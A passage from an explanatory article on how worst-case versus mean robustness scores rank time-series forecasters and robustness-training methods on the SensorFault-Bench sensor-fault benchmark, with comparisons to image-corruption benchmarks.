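Researchers who compare a model's performance across kinds of data, such as images from different regions or text about different groups of people, face the same choice. Their counterpart to the worst-scenario score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. Windmann and colleagues cite worst-case evaluation of this general kind, under changes in the data, as a precedent for their maximum.

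The usual alternative to worst-group accuracy is accuracy over the whole test set, which weights each group by its size. A small group therefore has even less influence than one fault scenario among eight. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the test set, and two invented classifiers perform as follows:

| | Accuracy on the other 95% | Accuracy on the small group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
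| Classifier 1 | 96% | 40% | 93.2% |
| Classifier 2 | 92% | 85% | 91.7% |

Classifier 1 leads by 1.5 percentage points overall but trails by 45 points on the small group. Weighting the two groups equally puts classifier 2 ahead, 88.5% to 68%, so in this case the ranking changes even without a worst-case score. Anyone comparing a worst-group score with an average should check whether the average weights groups equally or by size.

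### When the two rankings disagree

The choice of formula can change how two models rank only when each does better than the other under some faults. Models with different weak points, such as the two agents in the earlier GAIA table, easily meet this condition.

That isn't enough by itself. The models also have to differ in how far their harm is concentrated in one scenario. For $n$ scenarios, the worst scenario's share of the extra error is

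$$c(f) = \frac{D_{\text{worst}}(f) - 1}{n\,\big(D_{\text{mean}}(f) - 1\big)}$$

provided that the faults do some harm on average. Rearranging gives

$$D_{\text{worst}}(f) - 1 = n\,c(f)\,\big(D_{\text{mean}}(f) - 1\big)$$

so a model with a better mean loses on the worst scenario if its concentration is higher by a larger factor than its mean harm is lower. On Traffic, DLinear's mean harm is 1.14 times the GRU's (0.081 against 0.071), but the GRU's concentration is 1.83 times DLinear's, so they swap. TSMixer's mean harm is 1.59 times the GRU's, and the GRU's concentration is only 1.56 times TSMixer's. The GRU just stays ahead of TSMixer, with a worst-scenario score of 1.284 against 1.290.

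The two rankings are identical when every model has the same concentration. This happens if the models differ only in their overall sensitivity and the faults harm them all in the same proportions, for example if a stuck sensor does three times as much damage as noise to every model. Sharing a hardest scenario makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If model B's degradation with a stuck sensor were 1.31 instead of 1.30, that fault would be the worst for both A and B, but they would still swap places between the two rankings.

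Forecasting models tend to share their hardest faults because much of the difficulty comes from the task. Windmann and colleagues ran the oil-temperature test mentioned earlier on all seven models, not only PatchTST. At 96 hours ahead, the worst fault changed from missing or stuck readings to distorted values for every model. At 6 hours ahead, the same change occurred in six models, and the seventh was most sensitive to a distorted value both before and after.

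Some agreement is also automatic, since the worst result is part of the mean. Suppose each model's results in $n$ scenarios were independent draws from one normal distribution, so that no model was more robust than another in general. The correlation across models between the mean and the worst result would still be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\; s_n}$$

where $s_n$ is the standard deviation of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws. That comes to 0.77 for three scenarios, 0.58 for eight and 0.23 for 100. A high correlation between the two rankings is therefore less impressive in a test with three scores, like the one for agents, than in one with eight. In a test with 180 attacks, there is little reason to expect the average to predict the worst case.

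Readers can often tell from the two published scores alone whether the choice between them matters for a particular pair of models. If model F's worst-scenario score is lower than model G's mean, F wins on both scores and on every rule whose result lies between the mean and the maximum, such as the mean of the worst $k$ scenarios. On the transformer data, the GRU's worst-scenario score of 1.064 is below every other model's mean, the lowest of which is 1.093, so its first place doesn't depend on the rule. On the wind turbine, the GRU passes the same test against every model except Chronos-2. On Traffic, DLinear and the GRU each pass it only against PatchTST and Chronos-2, so which of the two ranks higher does depend on the rule.

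## Judging methods that are meant to improve robustness

Developers also use robustness scores to decide whether a training method works, for example whether adding noise to the training data makes a forecaster more robust to faulty sensors. The mean and the maximum respond to different improvements, so the choice of published score influences what developers try to improve.

### Comparing a model with itself

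The cleanest test trains the same kind of model twice on the same data, once with the method and once without. If $f_b$ is the version without the method and $f'$ the version with it, the change in the worst-scenario score is

$$\Delta D_{\text{worst}} = D_{\text{worst}}(f') - D_{\text{worst}}(f_b)$$

A negative change is an improvement. The same calculation gives the changes in the mean-scenario score, the clean error and the fault-time error.

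Without this pairing, differences between models can hide the effect of the method. On the Beijing air-quality data, Windmann and colleagues measured a worst-scenario degradation of 1.628 for DLinear and 1.251 for the GRU. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs with small changes calculated to raise its error, lowered DLinear's degradation to 1.293. DLinear still degraded more than the untreated GRU, even though the method had reduced DLinear's degradation by 0.335.

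Even a paired change in degradation can mislead, because a method can improve the ratio by making clean forecasts worse. Two results for the forecaster TSMixer show the problem:

| Method and dataset | Change in clean error | Change in worst-scenario error | Change in worst-scenario degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, Beijing Air | +0.105 | +0.103 | −0.038 |
| Adversarial training, Traffic | −0.061 | −0.031 | +0.083 |

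On Beijing Air, randomized training (training on randomly disturbed inputs) raised TSMixer's clean error by 29% and its worst-scenario error by 25%. Degradation, the ratio of worst-scenario error to clean error, therefore fell, although the forecasts were worse with or without a fault. On Traffic, adversarial training lowered both errors, but the ratio rose. A developer who looked only at degradation would make the wrong choice in both cases.

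### What the mean and the maximum miss

Suppose one method halves model A's stuck-sensor degradation, and another removes all the harm from the seven mild faults.

| | Stuck sensor | Seven others | Mean-scenario score | Worst-scenario score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.00 | 1.05 each | 1.294 | 3.00 |
| With the stuck-sensor fix | 1.50 | 1.05 each | 1.106 | 1.50 |
| With the mild-fault fix | 3.00 | 1.00 each | 1.250 | 3.00 |

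The mild-fault fix makes the model immune to seven of the eight faults and improves the mean by 0.044. But it doesn't change the worst-scenario score, and a stuck sensor still triples the error.

The stuck-sensor fix ranks higher by the mean here only because the mild faults did so little harm to begin with. If their scores had started at 1.30, a method that cut them to 1.05 would lower the mean by 0.219, compared with 0.188 for the stuck-sensor fix. The method that did nothing about the severe failure would then rank higher.

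The maximum has a different limitation. If a method lowers only the worst degradation, from $D_{(1)}$ to $x$, and the second-worst is $D_{(2)}$, then

$$\Delta D_{\text{worst}} = \max\{x, D_{(2)}\} - D_{(1)}$$

Fixing one scenario can't improve the worst-scenario score by more than the gap between the worst and second-worst scenarios. For model A that gap is 1.95, so the score reflects the full effect of the stuck-sensor fix. If noise caused a degradation of 2.50, the same fix would improve the score by only 0.50, and the new score would measure degradation from noise instead of from a stuck sensor.

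Model B's worst-scenario and mean scores are equal because its degradation is 1.30 under every fault. If a method removed all the harm from seven of these faults, B's mean would fall to 1.04, but its worst-scenario score would stay at 1.30. An unchanged worst-scenario score is therefore weak evidence that a method doesn't work.

### Seven methods on SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues tested seven methods on five kinds of forecaster. The table gives the average change in worst-scenario degradation for each dataset.

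| Method | How it works | Beijing Air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on input changes calculated to do harm | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Randomized training | Trains on randomly disturbed inputs | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | Trains on simulated sensor faults | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
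| Ensemble | Combines forecasts from several trained models | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Randomized smoothing | Combines one model's forecasts for several noisy copies of the input | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |
| Adaptive robust loss | Adjusts how much large errors count in training | −0.024 | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| RevIN | Rescales each input window by its own average and spread | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

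Adversarial and randomized training helped most on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, where distorted values, especially noise, do the most damage. Without any method, the five forecasters had an average worst-scenario degradation of 1.382 on Beijing Air, and adversarial training removed roughly a third of the extra error. It lowered degradation for all five forecasters in all three training runs, which makes this the most convincing result in the table.

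On Traffic, where missing and stuck readings do the most damage, adversarial training raised degradation slightly. This may be because the small changes it makes to individual readings resemble noise much more than they resemble a long flat stretch. The training still lowered the average clean error by 0.020 and the average worst-scenario error by 0.016.

RevIN is the clearest example of a method that improves accuracy on clean data but reduces robustness. On Traffic it lowered the clean error by 0.063, the largest reduction of the seven methods, but raised degradation by 0.267, roughly doubling the extra error of the four forecasters that used it. (PatchTST wasn't included because it already has a similar step.) The smaller clean error accounts for only part of the increase in degradation, since the worst-scenario error also rose by 0.071.

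RevIN calculates each sensor's average and standard deviation within the input window, uses them to rescale the readings, and then uses the same two numbers to convert the forecast back to the original scale. If a sensor sticks for most of the window, its standard deviation is close to zero, so the converted forecast will be nearly flat. Windmann and colleagues think these distorted statistics could explain the results but haven't isolated the cause.

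The verdict on RevIN also depends on how severe the faults are. With severities drawn mostly from the mild end, its effect on the worst-scenario error on Traffic went from +0.071 to −0.002, although degradation still rose by 0.128. Someone who expects mostly mild faults might reasonably keep RevIN.

Replacing the maximum with the mean changed which method was best on only one dataset, ETTh1, where all the methods except RevIN had effects close to zero. The ensemble was best by the maximum, with a change of −0.005. Adaptive robust loss was best by the mean, with a change of −0.011, even though it raised the average clean error by 0.033 and the average error over the eight faults by 0.028. The two scores moved in opposite directions in four of the 28 combinations of method and dataset, and none of those changes was larger than 0.024.

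### Averaging over forecasters

The maximum prevents good results under seven faults from hiding a failure under the eighth. But the figures in the table are averages over forecasters, and one forecaster can dominate an average just as one fault can. This happened with fault augmentation on Beijing Air:

| Training seed | Average change, all five forecasters | PatchTST | Average change, other four |
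|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.039 | −0.064 | −0.033 |
| 1001 | −0.218 | −1.015 | −0.018 |
| 1002 | +0.009 | +0.161 | −0.029 |

At seed 1001, PatchTST happened to have the severe weakness to spikes described earlier. Fault augmentation cut its degradation from 3.460 to 2.445, a large improvement but still a bad result. This made the average improvement look excellent, although the method helped the other four forecasters very little. At seed 1002, PatchTST got worse and the average improvement became negative, while the other four again improved slightly.

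The ensemble's average on Beijing Air was even less stable, at −0.422 with seed 1001 and +0.092 with seed 1002. PatchTST again accounted for most of both figures.

An average can also hide a consistent difference between forecasters. Fault augmentation had the best average change of any method on Traffic, but only because PatchTST improved by 0.174. The other four forecasters got worse by 0.012 on average. The pattern was the same with the other two seeds, and the GRU got worse with all three. An engineer forecasting traffic therefore has good reason to try fault augmentation with PatchTST, but has reason not to use it with a GRU.

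Confidence intervals don't fully solve this problem. Windmann and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the five forecasters. For fault augmentation on Beijing Air at seed 42, the interval ran from −0.062 to −0.011, but the averages at the other two seeds fell outside it because the interval doesn't account for variation between training runs.

The median would be steadier, at −0.049, −0.023 and −0.023 for the three seeds, but it would hide PatchTST's large improvement and its later decline. It is better to publish the change for every forecaster and seed, as Windmann and colleagues do.

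### Training on the scored faults

A developer can improve either headline number by training a model on the eight faults that the benchmark tests. The model may then score well on those faults without becoming more robust to others.

Readers therefore need to know which faults the developer used. Dai and colleagues distinguish between developers who know all the attacks in the test, some of them or none. Their leaderboard also lists the share of the test's attacks that each classifier was trained on. That share was 8.84% for the classifier with the best average score and 11.60% for the one with the best worst-case score.

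SensorFault-Bench deals with this by providing seven types of fault for training, none of which it scores. They are related to the scored faults but not identical. The scored drift adds a constant offset and the scored attenuation shrinks readings, while the training faults include offsets that grow over time and changes that enlarge readings. Other training faults cut off extreme readings or simulate packet loss by dropping short bursts of readings. Of the seven methods, only fault augmentation uses the training faults.

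Keeping the two sets separate is necessary but may not be enough. Researchers working on the image benchmark ImageNet-C had already taken this precaution. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports record results on ImageNet-C for a network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, and notes that neither method uses the benchmark's corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed why such results need care. They trained networks on several kinds of altered images, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Training on geometric changes such as shifts helped a lot, but training on color changes didn't. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look much like a blur.

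They then trained networks with 512 combinations of image changes and measured how close each combination came to each test corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the network's error was above 0.6, so closer training images generally meant fewer errors. A small share of similar images was enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise rose only when almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

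Mintun and colleagues built a new test from corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. Methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on it, although some still beat ordinary training. Part of their success on ImageNet-C therefore came from their resemblance to its corruptions.

The same could be true of fault augmentation. Its packet-loss fault fills gaps with the last reading, which creates flat stretches. Stuck sensors and missing data, the faults that matter most on Traffic, create similar ones. Retraining PatchTST without the packet-loss fault would show how much of its gain depends on this resemblance. If real faults also create flat stretches, the gain is still useful, but it isn't evidence of robustness to faults in general.

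Another check is to add faults the benchmark doesn't cover. Laugros and colleagues look for these by measuring the overlap between a candidate corruption and every corruption already in the benchmark. If there is no overlap, a model can do well on the benchmark and still be vulnerable to the new corruption.

Attack benchmarks suggest how large such gaps can be. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten classifiers from RobustBench, whose leaderboards each cover one type of pixel change. Average robustness over several types of change was 12.3 percentage points lower than robustness to tiny changes to every pixel, and robustness to the worst type was 23.5 points lower.

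### Selecting models by the scored faults

A developer can also tune to the score without training on faults, by training many versions of a model and keeping the one that does best under the scored faults. SensorFault-Bench rules this out by choosing each model's settings using only clean validation data. The aim is to find methods that work without knowing in advance which fault will occur.

Windmann and colleagues tested how much this rule matters. For each of the seven methods on each of the four datasets, they searched again and kept the version with the lowest worst-scenario error on validation data with faults. The choice changed in 18 of the 28 searches. These are some of the resulting changes in worst-scenario degradation:

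| Method and dataset | Selected on clean data | Selected on data with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fault augmentation, Beijing Air | −0.039 | −0.090 |
| Fault augmentation, Traffic | −0.025 | −0.065 |
| Randomized training, wind turbine | −0.036 | −0.081 |
| Adaptive robust loss, wind turbine | +0.144 | +0.069 |
| Ensemble, Beijing Air | +0.007 | −0.011 |
| Adversarial training, Traffic | +0.023 | −0.001 |

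Few conclusions changed. For adversarial training, the ensemble and RevIN, 10 of the 12 average effects kept their sign, and the other two (the last two rows) were close to zero. The sizes of the effects changed much more, and fault augmentation's gain more than doubled on both datasets shown.

The larger gains may not all come from the methods. Windmann and colleagues repeated the selection only for the models with a method, while the comparison models kept the settings chosen on clean data. For PatchTST at seed 1001, choosing the runner-up configuration would alone have lowered degradation about twice as much as fault augmentation did. To separate the effect of a method from the effect of selection, a tester should use the same selection rule for the model with and without the method.

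An engineer who has recordings of the faults at a particular site should probably use them to choose a model. But the engineer then needs other recordings for the final test, preferably including some types of fault that were not in the first set.

### What developers gain from optimizing each score

When a benchmark reports a single headline number, developers can improve it in ways that don't help users. In each SensorFault-Bench result below, the headline number improved but something else got worse.

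| Headline number | Result that improves it | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-scenario degradation | Adaptive robust loss on ETTh1, −0.011 | Clean error, +0.033 |
| Worst-scenario degradation | Randomized training of TSMixer on Beijing Air, −0.038 | Clean error, +0.105 |
| Mean fault-time error | RevIN on Traffic, −0.011 | Worst-scenario error, +0.071 |
| Worst-scenario fault-time error | Adversarial training of TSMixer on Traffic, −0.031 | Worst-scenario degradation, +0.083 |

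The last row is the least worrying, because forecasts improved both with and without faults. The RevIN result is a real case similar to the mild-fault fix, but slightly worse, because the average error over the eight faults fell while the error under the most harmful one rose.

The choice of headline number also affects how developers train models. Jiang and Singh note that, in defending against several types of attack, training on the average over the types tends to preserve clean accuracy, while training on the worst attack for each image protects better against all the types together.

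The choice of headline score can also affect when developers stop training. Dai and colleagues tracked image classifiers during adversarial training and found that the average score generally rose with more training while the worst-case score fell. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average and left the worst case about the same. A developer trying to raise the average score would therefore train for longer and add data, while one trying to raise the worst-case score would stop early.

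Stopping early isn't clearly safer, however, because the fall in the worst-case score came from elastic distortions alone. The worst-case score for every other type of attack improved with more training, and a developer who stopped early to protect the headline number would give up those improvements.
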